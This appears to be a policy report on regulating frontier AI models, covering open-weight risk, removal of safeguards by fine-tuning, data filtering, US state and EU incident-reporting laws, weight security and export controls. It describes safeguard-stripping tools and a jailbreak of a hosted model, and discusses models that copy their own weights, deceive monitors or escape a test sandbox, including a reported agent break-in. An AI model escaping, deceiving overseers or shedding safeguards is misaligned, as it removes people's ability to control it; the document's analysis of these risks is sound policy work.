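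NTIA found that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with weapons than information on the internet did. Not knowing how to design a weapon may not be the main obstacle anyway, as an attacker also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. NTIA judged the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, and thought that help with phishing and similar deception might matter most in the near term. It was more worried that foreign governments could adapt American models for military and intelligence work without buying the chips needed to train their own, which would undercut American export controls.

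In the clearest case of harm, people were already using open image models to make sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. Most of these models were far too small to meet the executive order's definition, so a rule based on it would not have covered them. Keeping models closed did not fully prevent such abuse either, since someone had used a closed model to make the sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread online in early 2024.

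NTIA also listed many benefits. Open weights let universities, charities and small companies work with models they could not afford to train. Outsiders can audit a model instead of relying on the developer's claims, and security researchers can adapt one to detect threats without sending confidential data to another company. Open models might also reduce the economy's dependence on a few suppliers, and foreign countries that adopt American models might have less need for those of America's rivals. But NTIA cautioned that much research also requires training data and computing power, and that a very popular open model could create a new dependence.

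It considered restricting the publication of weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, and accepting or actively promoting openness. It chose monitoring, to be carried out in three stages.

The government would collect evidence by supporting research and by encouraging audits or, where appropriate, compelling them. For each risk, it would choose indicators that might give early warning, set a threshold for each, and decide in advance what it might do if one were crossed. Closed models would often give the best early warning, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later.

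For the evaluation, officials would measure the delay between a closed model's reaching an ability and an open model's matching it, which NTIA called the "policymaking runway", and compare the indicators with their thresholds. They would not rely on a model's size alone. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests, although only the older, larger model met the order's definition.

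If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, the government could require a licence before release, allow the public to use certain models only through hosted services, or, in the extreme case, forbid their distribution. It could also target things other than the models, such as the materials that a weapon requires.

In July 2024, NTIA recommended no restriction because it thought the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. A ban would also have stopped much of the research that could supply the missing evidence. The position was reasonable at the time, but it depended on a monitoring system that did not exist. NTIA said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively. A year later, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan made it federal policy to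 encourage open-weight models.

### Who has to prove what

If the evidence supports neither side, the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. Those who favour publication want regulators to show harm before restricting it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a rule making developers responsible for how others use their models would be hard or impossible for open developers to follow, since they cannot see or stop that use. Such a rule would favour companies with closed models, which already decide by themselves what billions of requests may contain. Other opponents of restriction told NTIA that the US Constitution protects the publication of weights as speech, as some courts have held for software. Another objection is that a national restriction achieves little if developers abroad keep publishing comparable models.

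People who favour restriction start from the fact that nobody can reverse a publication. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, warned of disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure, and looked for other ways of getting the benefits of openness. Closed hosting does at least give the developer something to do about abuse. OpenAI told NTIA that it had disrupted hackers linked to foreign states who were using ChatGPT, which it could do because they were using its servers. (NTIA drew a second lesson from the story, that hostile states may use closed models even when open ones are available.)

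The hardest objection to the marginal-risk test, which NTIA raised against its own recommendation, is that proof that a kind of model is too dangerous to publish may come only after someone has published one, because most research examines models that are already public. Waiting for that proof would defeat the purpose of limiting publication.

Testing closed models first partly addresses the risk from open ones. If a hosted model turns out to give novices real help with a weapon, officials have a warning before an open model can provide the same help, and the developer can still restrict the hosted one. The value of the warning depends on how long open models take to catch up. Writers in 2025 and 2026 commonly estimated six to twelve months, which is ample time to run tests but rather short for passing a law. A government that wants to use the warning would need the legal powers in place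 beforehand.

The burden of proof need not be the same for every model. If publishing a small model that writes poor phishing emails turns out to be a mistake, the damage is limited. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could do so much harm that a regulator could reasonably ask its developer for evidence of safety before release. It is unclear, though, how anyone would produce such evidence for a model that its users can alter.

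### Whether safeguards survive publication

Researchers have tried to make refusals and similar protections harder to remove, with little success. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reviewed these attempts. Attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of further training, and often far fewer. (A step is one small adjustment of the weights, and training a model from scratch takes a great many of them.)

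By 2026, removing a model's safeguards no longer required an expert. In May, the Financial Times and the AI safety group Alice tested altered versions of models from Meta and Google, and The Irish Times carried the results. A reporter's team removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions about poisons that the original had refused, and an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 complied with requests concerning chemical attack, credit-card theft and child sexual abuse. The developer of one removal tool said that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total, and that he had removed the safeguards from Google's newer Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures are his own, and the download count does not measure misuse. Dagens PS's *Enkla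 verktyg tar bort chattbotarnas restriktioner* reported that Google called the problem a known technical challenge for open models and that Meta had not commented.

The test shows little about marginal risk, because a model's answer may be wrong, or no better than what a search engine would find. Finding out requires removing the safeguards and then measuring what the model can do.

OpenAI did so before publishing its own open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that developers usually report how often the released model refuses requests, although an attacker would modify it first. They assumed an attacker with good technical knowledge, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still could not train such a model from scratch. They then simulated the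 attack by using OpenAI's best training methods to modify the larger model, which has about 120 billion parameters. One version, changed only to remove its refusals, complied with nearly every unsafe request and did as well as before on a test of scientific knowledge. They trained other versions further to make them as capable as possible in biology or cyberattack.

The first of the comparison's two baselines was o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had placed below "High" on its own scale of danger. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It scored about the same as o3 on four further tests with the non-profit SecureBio. The altered model fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.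 It also did worse than o3 at cyberattack.

The other baseline was models people could already download, chiefly those from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (Kimi K2) and Alibaba (Qwen3). The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but only by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it averaged about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues gave the rival models no harmful training, so the true gap is probably smaller. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities available in open models without significantly advancing them. An internal advisory group agreed that the altered model did not reach High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and the company published the weights.

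This is a much better test than counting refusals, and a regulator could require something like it. But OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had set itself, and few other developers could put the same resources into the attack. The second baseline also moves. If every new model adds 5% to what people can already download, each release looks marginal, but after fifteen releases the total has doubled. NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another. A fixed ceiling such as High prevents this drift if the developer keeps to it. Tse and colleagues add that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm a model will eventually do, since others will keep improving it, and they propose fixed triggers for testing it again.

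### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that refuses to share knowledge still has it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to keep the model from acquiring the knowledge. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), some on the full data and some on data without texts related to biological threats.

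Their filter worked in two stages. The first searched every document for terms from a list and passed the more than 90% that contained too few of them. The rest went to a small trained classifier, which selected the documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

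O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice biology questions that experts regard as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models remained substantially resistant, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. An attacker would therefore have to teach a filtered model the subject instead of recovering knowledge it already contained.

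A cruder attempt at OpenAI, which roughly halved the amount of some biological material in the training data for gpt-oss, achieved less. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without that reduction, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology than one would expect. The experiments differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a model can presumably still learn a fact when only half the documents containing it are removed, rather than all of them.

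Filtering has limits. A filtered model can still use the missing knowledge if a user supplies it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another technique, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this, but none of their defences held when they combined further training with supplied documents. Their models were also small and weak by the standards of 2025, and a larger one might work out from general biology some of what the filter had removed. Filtering seems harder to apply to cyberattack, because the dangerous skill is so close to ordinary programming.

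Developers also have to filter training data months before there is a model to test, whereas they can test a finished model or add refusals to it in the weeks before release. A regulator who wanted filtered data would need to know that early which models developers intended to publish.

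## How the first frontier AI laws defined escape and loss of control, 2024 to 2026

In August 2024, a month after NTIA recommended leaving published weights unrestricted, the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Its duties would have begun before a developer trained a model, and developers would have had to report certain events, including the escape of a model's weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted narrower laws, and the European Union (EU) regulates the same kind of model under its AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. All of these texts address the escape of weights from a developer and models that evade control, but they differ considerably on when the government becomes involved.

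### SB 1047 and the veto

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A company that fine-tuned such a model would also have counted as a developer if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

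Before training, the developer would have had to protect the model against intruders, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it for anything beyond training and evaluation.

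The bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence safety incident" had two parts. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and it had to do so in one of four ways:

- the model autonomously did something other than what a user had requested;
- someone stole, misused, accidentally released or gained unauthorized access to the weights, or the weights escaped;
- technical or administrative controls failed critically; or
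- someone used the model without authorization to cause or enable critical harm.

An incident was reportable even if nobody had been hurt, and events during tests were not exempt. Theft and escape were in the same category, so a developer that found its weights on a server it didn't recognize could report this before working out whether a person or the model had put them there. The developer had to report within 72 hours of learning of the incident, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred.

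Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and so would burden even basic uses of a large model. He also thought it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed. Supporters had argued that the bill's thresholds exempted small companies and that the state could raise those thresholds. After the veto, Wiener said that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced no binding restrictions from American policymakers, and that their voluntary commitments were unenforceable.

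Newsom was right that the bill could not have covered a cheap but dangerous model. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year from 2027, but the bill fixed the $100 million cost minimum, adjusting it only for inflation. That gap is a better argument for adding a second test than for leaving the largest models without any rule. The same criticism applies to the law Newsom signed a year later, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

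### The shift to disclosure

After the veto Newsom convened a group of experts, whose report of June 2025 recommended transparency and incident reporting. The law that followed was SB 53, again by Wiener. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. (The newsletter's publisher, the Center for AI Safety, had sponsored the earlier bill.)

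The enacted text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches catastrophic risk, and to comply with it. Each developer therefore writes much of the standard that applies to it, and one that promises little can comply easily, although the public can see how little it has promised. The law has no shutdown duty and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. An earlier draft would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final text does not.

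Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and two states have largely followed it. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature had passed in June 2025, originally prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She signed it on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the March 2026 amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with California's. In June 2026 the Illinois General Assembly sent the governor SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which he signed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's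 *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a national standard in practice, because developers will operate their models in those states anyway.

All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they count later fine-tuning by the developer towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each model and report incidents, but only large ones need a framework. New York's act applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. SB 53 has neither limit, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that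 the law may therefore apply to developers outside California.

The EU set its threshold ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, whatever the developer's revenue, and the European Commission can also designate models below that line. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect them against cyberattack and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives the detail in its chapter on safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the Code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused. Providers that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's duties.

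### What counts as an escape

SB 53 requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of four things:

1. Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorization, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves "catastrophic" for a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
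3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. The model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois use almost the same words. None of the three laws defines "loss of control", so a developer has to decide, for example, whether a model that ignores one instruction to stop is out of control or has merely malfunctioned. In practice, the injury condition will probably decide most cases before anyone has to answer that question.

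The condition has odd results. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the weights of a model that could help design a biological weapon. Under SB 1047, the developer would have had 72 hours to report the theft. Under the three state laws, the developer does not have to report it until it leads to someone's death or injury, which might happen years later or in a way that nobody can trace to the stolen copy. The developer also does not have to report a model that copies its own weights to an outside server through an ordinary software flaw, as long as the model hurts nobody and does not deceive the developer.

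The injury condition fits poorly with the legislature's own findings in SB 53, where it explains that prompt reports inform public authorities of ongoing and emerging risks so that the government can respond. The condition has a practical basis, since companies face attempted intrusions constantly and an injury is easier to verify than an increase in risk. But a law could exclude trivial intrusions without waiting for an injury, as SB 1047 did by requiring a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm.

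New York's RAISE Act, as Governor Hochul first signed it, counted incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to a summary in the National Law Review. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced this test with California's four categories. A later federal bill, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), keeps those categories in its text dated 22 July but drops the injury condition from the first and third, so any exfiltration of weights or loss of control would count.

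SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers defines the same term slightly more widely. There, the exfiltration of weights counts if it causes injury or any damage to or loss of property. This wider definition helps determine which employees have special protection if they raise concerns, namely those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of such incidents. It does not extend the developer's duty to report.

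The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Its recitals, which explain the law without adding duties, mention models that copy themselves, accidental leaks and theft. The Code's safety and security chapter is more specific. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They must also report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, expressly including the exfiltration of weights, whether by people or by the model itself. They must do so even if no one is injured, which seems to go beyond the Act's own definition. A signatory would therefore have to report the stolen weights in the example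 above under the Code, but not yet under California's law.

### Tests and internal use

A model can get out of control before its developer offers it to customers, and the American laws partly address this. Each law requires the incident form to record whether the event was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A large developer's framework must also address the risk that a model circumvents oversight inside the company, and the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries may give officials some warning of dangers before anyone is injured, although they are confidential and written by the developer.

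Only the fourth category of incident, deception, has an exception for tests. Deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Suppose testers leave a monitoring program's settings within a model's reach to see whether it will secretly switch the program off. If it does, the developer does not have to report it. If the same model does the same thing while writing code for the company's engineers, the developer must report it, provided that the event shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

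Harder cases arise when a test produces behavior it was not designed to measure. Suppose a model taking a hacking test leaves its sandbox and breaks into another company's computers, as an OpenAI agent did in July 2026. The exception would probably not help the developer, because testers designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. But breaking out does not in itself deceive the developer. If nobody is injured and the damage is below $1 billion, the three state laws require a report only if the model also misled the people or programs monitoring it and the risk condition is met. Under SB 1047, the developer would have asked whether the model had acted other than at a user's request and thereby demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under the Code, the intrusion could well be a serious cybersecurity breach even if the model hid nothing.

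The Code applies to the whole life of a model, including its development, so it can cover incidents before release. But the Act may not apply to a company that keeps a model off the European market and uses it only for internal work, not to provide anything to customers. This gap is serious if developers increasingly reserve their most capable models for their own research.

### Deadlines, penalties and enforcement

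| Text | Who is covered | Weights stolen or escaped | Loss of control | Tests and internal use | Deadline for reports | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Counts if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Autonomous behaviour counts on the same condition | Count | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger |
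| EU AI Act and Code (fines since August 2026) | Presumed above 10^25 operations; the Commission can add others | Counts under the Code as a serious cybersecurity breach | A risk to assess; reportable if it causes serious harm or such a breach | Count, except perhaps for purely internal models | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, California (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Counts if death or injury results | Counts if it causes death or injury; deception of the developer may count without harm | Count, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
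| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | As in California, for models with a link to the state; academic research exempt | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | As in California | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million |

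Under the Code, once a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement, it has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Under the states' 24-hour rule, a developer must report to whichever authority suits the danger, such as the police, which may not be the office that collects the other reports.

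SB 1047 would have required developers to report incidents even if nobody was hurt, but its large fines applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the state laws that followed, most reports are required only if there was an injury, but a developer can be fined for failing to report whether or not the delay did any damage. SB 1047's approach is better for prevention because officials learn of the danger earlier, but it would also have needed officials able to judge whether an incident had really raised the risk.

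The maximum fines differ by orders of magnitude. For a model whose training computation cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed up to $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. SB 53 allows $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for a developer just large enough to be liable and a far smaller share for the leading companies. New York's act originally allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, but amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The European maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents in all three states, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so.

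New York and Illinois have added oversight provisions that California lacks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains that New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules and consider further reporting requirements. The department might therefore be able to ask for reports of some incidents that the amended definition leaves out. Illinois requires a yearly audit by an independent firm with no financial interest in the developer. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and mainly checks whether the developer has complied with its framework and publication duties, so a developer with a weak framework could receive a clean audit.

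All three states would let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's. In Illinois, the federal rule must also require comparable audits.

In Europe, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaching them until 2 August 2026. It can now also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine is known from the first two months of enforcement, as expected, because the Commission must first send a provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply.

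### Published weights

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from people who feared that its shutdown duty would make it impossible to publish weights. Developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded, so a duty to shut down every copy would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. Before the final vote, the legislature narrowed the duty to cover the training of a model, along with the model and its derivatives where the developer controlled them. A full shutdown by a company that had published its weights would therefore have stopped only its own training and service.

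The bill would also have required operators of large data centres to be able to shut down whatever a customer was training or running, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined a computing cluster as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days. Running a downloaded model takes far less computing power, so this duty would also not have covered most copies of published models.

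The heavier burden on open developers was the duty to consider what other people might do with a model. Tests before release had to cover later modifications, including the removal of safeguards, and the developer could not publish the model if it or a derivative posed an unreasonable risk. The definition of a derivative was poorly drafted, because it included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy that someone had spent $200 training to stop refusing requests, though the testing duty suggests that this was a mistake.

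The state laws of 2025 and 2026 barely mention publishing weights. They treat it as one way of deploying a model, so the developer has to issue the usual transparency report. The frameworks they require must explain how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, but this requirement no longer applies once the weights are published. Someone who downloads a frontier model and modifies it does not become a frontier developer unless the modification itself uses more than 10^26 operations, so in practice nobody has duties under these laws for an altered copy. However, if the altered copy injures someone, the original developer might have to report an unauthorized modification of its weights. That could depend on whether its licence allowed the change, and the developer would first have to find out what happened.

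These laws settle one part of the dispute over marginal risk. SB 53 and its two successors disregard the risk from information a model provides if the public can already get substantially the same information from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to similar models that people have already downloaded, at least where the danger comes from information the model provides. SB 1047's rule was weaker because it excluded only covered models as alternative sources, so a developer could have pointed to a smaller one.

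The EU explicitly exempts open models from some requirements. If a provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model, it does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. The largest version of Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the European threshold and below the American ones.

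The provider of such an open-weight model has the same duties as a closed developer, though the Code makes some allowance for publication. Signatories must consider how they release the model when judging whether its safeguards withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. They have to protect the weights only until they publish them, and don't have to protect them at all if a more capable model is already available for download. Under guidelines from the Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes far less.

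A recall order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded, but the Act also requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10^25 threshold or of learning that it will. For a large model, the notice can come during or even before training, before the developer has released any copies.

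## Guarding and licensing unpublished weights, 2024 to 2026

Developers and governments can do much more about unpublished weights than about published ones. Developers can guard the files, and governments can require a licence to send them abroad. American states have so far left security to developers, and none sets a minimum standard for it.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, provides the usual scale for rating the security of model weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. The report focuses on weights because a thief who has them avoids nearly all the expense of developing a frontier model. It cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model costs less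 than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture (the design of its network), but might be able to work that out from the weights.

The report lists 38 methods of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. Each security level (SL) is meant to stop attackers of the matching class and all weaker ones.

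| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their standard operations | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
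| SL5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

These figures predate models such as Mythos that can find serious software flaws quickly. An attacker with $10,000 can probably do more now than RAND assumed.

Developers don't publish the security level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have started on SL4. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its new security standard should protect weights against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not against states that single the company out. That is roughly SL3 at best. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to specify what SL5 requires of a data centre, appeared only in 2026, so developers are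 unlikely to meet it yet. If these estimates are right, a major intelligence service that made stealing a developer's weights a priority would probably succeed.

### Limiting the flow of data

RAND notes that frontier weights take up terabytes, so unauthorized copying is easier to spot or prevent than the theft of a short document.

If a model's weights take up one terabyte and the developer limits outbound traffic from the machines that hold them to one megabit per second, copying the weights out would take about 93 days. Over a fast data-centre link of ten gigabits per second, it would take about 13 minutes. Three months gives a security team a reasonable chance of noticing the theft, whether the thief is a person or the model itself. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound traffic in this way.

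A thief can cut the 93 days to 23 by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to a quarter of its size but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The limit also works only if it is in equipment that the intruder does not control, and it does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

Customers need a connection too. One megabit per second carries about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. If 100,000 customers each received 50 words a second, the link would have to carry 240 megabits per second, enough to send out the whole terabyte in a little over nine hours. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the weights on inner machines and letting only text pass to the outer ones. RAND similarly recommends, from SL3 upwards, interfaces that let staff and software use the weights but not copy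 them.

### Distillation

Even if a developer protects the weights perfectly, a rival can still distill the model using only the answers the developer sells.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata and information from other companies. The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which explains why such a campaign is hard to detect by looking at one customer at a time. If every answer ran to 1,000 words, the answers would total less than 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the file in the example above, and they would be sent out in the same way as other customers' answers.

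This is decent evidence that somebody queried Claude in bulk. It is weaker evidence of who did it, since outsiders cannot check the account records, and it does not show how much of Claude's ability the rivals copied. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in making the accusation. The three American security agencies later accused six Chinese firms, which gives the claim some support, although the agencies may have relied partly on the accusing companies' own records.

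A provider can give worse answers to customers it suspects of imitating its model. According to akashtalole, a personal blog and so a weak source, when a request to Anthropic's Fable 5 looks like distillation, an older and less capable model answers it instead. This limits what a rival learns, but some honest customers also get worse answers.

Knowledge of how to build a model can also spread without the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research ideas and lists 44 ways to steal them. These ideas are in code, documents and people's heads, so a developer cannot protect them by securing one file. An employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation, which a limit on outbound data would not prevent.

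### The AI Diffusion Rule

Security measures are meant to stop theft, whereas export controls apply to transfers the developer makes willingly. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American export control written for model weights. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while letting countries and companies that accepted security conditions obtain the best American models and chips.

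The rule added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the threshold that the American state laws later adopted. A companion provision extended the control to weights produced abroad with chips subject to American rules.

The control had large exemptions. It did not apply to published weights, or to unpublished models less powerful than the best open-weight one. Companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 allied countries could move weights to most destinations without applying for a licence. Anyone who did need a licence could generally expect to be refused. The exemption for weaker models made sense, because there is little point in licensing a file when anyone can download a better one. But the control would have covered fewer models each time someone published the weights of a stronger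 one.

Exporters never had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its duties were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and companies could not be sure which parts still applied. BIS rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about chips. The rescission removed both 4E091 and the companion provision on weights produced abroad (National Law Review, 2026).

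American export law therefore no longer has any control written specifically for model weights. Commerce still has general powers over technology that might reach a prohibited user or serve a prohibited purpose, and an unpublished weights file very probably counts as technology in this sense. It can also write privately to a single company and tell it to apply for a licence, as it did in June 2026. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification for models that meet set technical criteria, which would at least let every developer know whether its models were covered.

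### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, for the general public, had extra filters against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards by wording their requests in a certain way. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

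The order, which formally restricted only foreigners, took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. A company might know where a customer is connecting from or which country issued their credit card, but neither proves citizenship.

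Anthropic complied with the directive and objected to it the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern, that the bypass was narrow, and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that no developer could release a new model if a narrow bypass justified a recall, because every known safeguard has some weakness of this kind. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in statute.

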